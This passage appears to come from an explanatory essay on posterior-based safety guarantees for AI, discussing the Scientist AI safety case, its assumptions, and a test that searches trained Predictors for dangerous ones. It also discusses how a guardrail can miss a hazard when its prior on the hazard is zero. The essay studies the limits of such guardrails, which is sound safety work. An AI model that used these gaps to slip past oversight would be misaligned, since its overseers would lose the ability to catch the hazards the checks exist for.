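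A forecaster extrapolating the curve $y=x^2$ beyond $x=1$ might assume only that the slope there is between 0 and 6. The height at $x=3$ is then between 1 and 13, which includes both the parabola's 9 and the tangent's 5, and this range doesn't depend on how likely either curve is. But more data between 0 and 1 won't narrow it, and someone who needs to know whether the height exceeds 7 gets no answer. Assuming slopes between 0 and 1 would give a narrower range that excludes both curves, so a set of distributions can be wrong too. Sets are also generally harder to compute with than a single posterior, which is already too hard to compute for large networks.

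### The case for relying on a posterior anyway

Defenders of these proposals can point out that no method is safe under unrestricted shift. An ensemble, a single network or a human expert given data only between 0 and 1 can't tell the parabola from the tangent either. Bengio and colleagues add that testing can't cover every possible query and answer, and that a system that has shown no bad behaviour in tests still isn't guaranteed to be safe.

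Designers who build on a posterior must at least state their assumptions. In the safety case for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues reserve the labels "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow deductively, and use "claim" and "assumption" for those that depend on judgement. They also propose a test that could refute part of the case. It involves training many Predictors, searching each loss band for dangerous ones, and rejecting the claim that $R$ is small if the search finds many. They acknowledge that an unsuccessful search would not establish that $R$ is small.

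Several of the assumptions above are hard to check. For example, choosing $\alpha$ for the shortlist guardrail requires the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody can look up. But a reviewer can write down a theory in which an action causes a specific hazard, and ask what prior probability the system gave that theory. If that probability is zero, the theory will never lead the guardrail to warn about the hazard, however much data the system collects.
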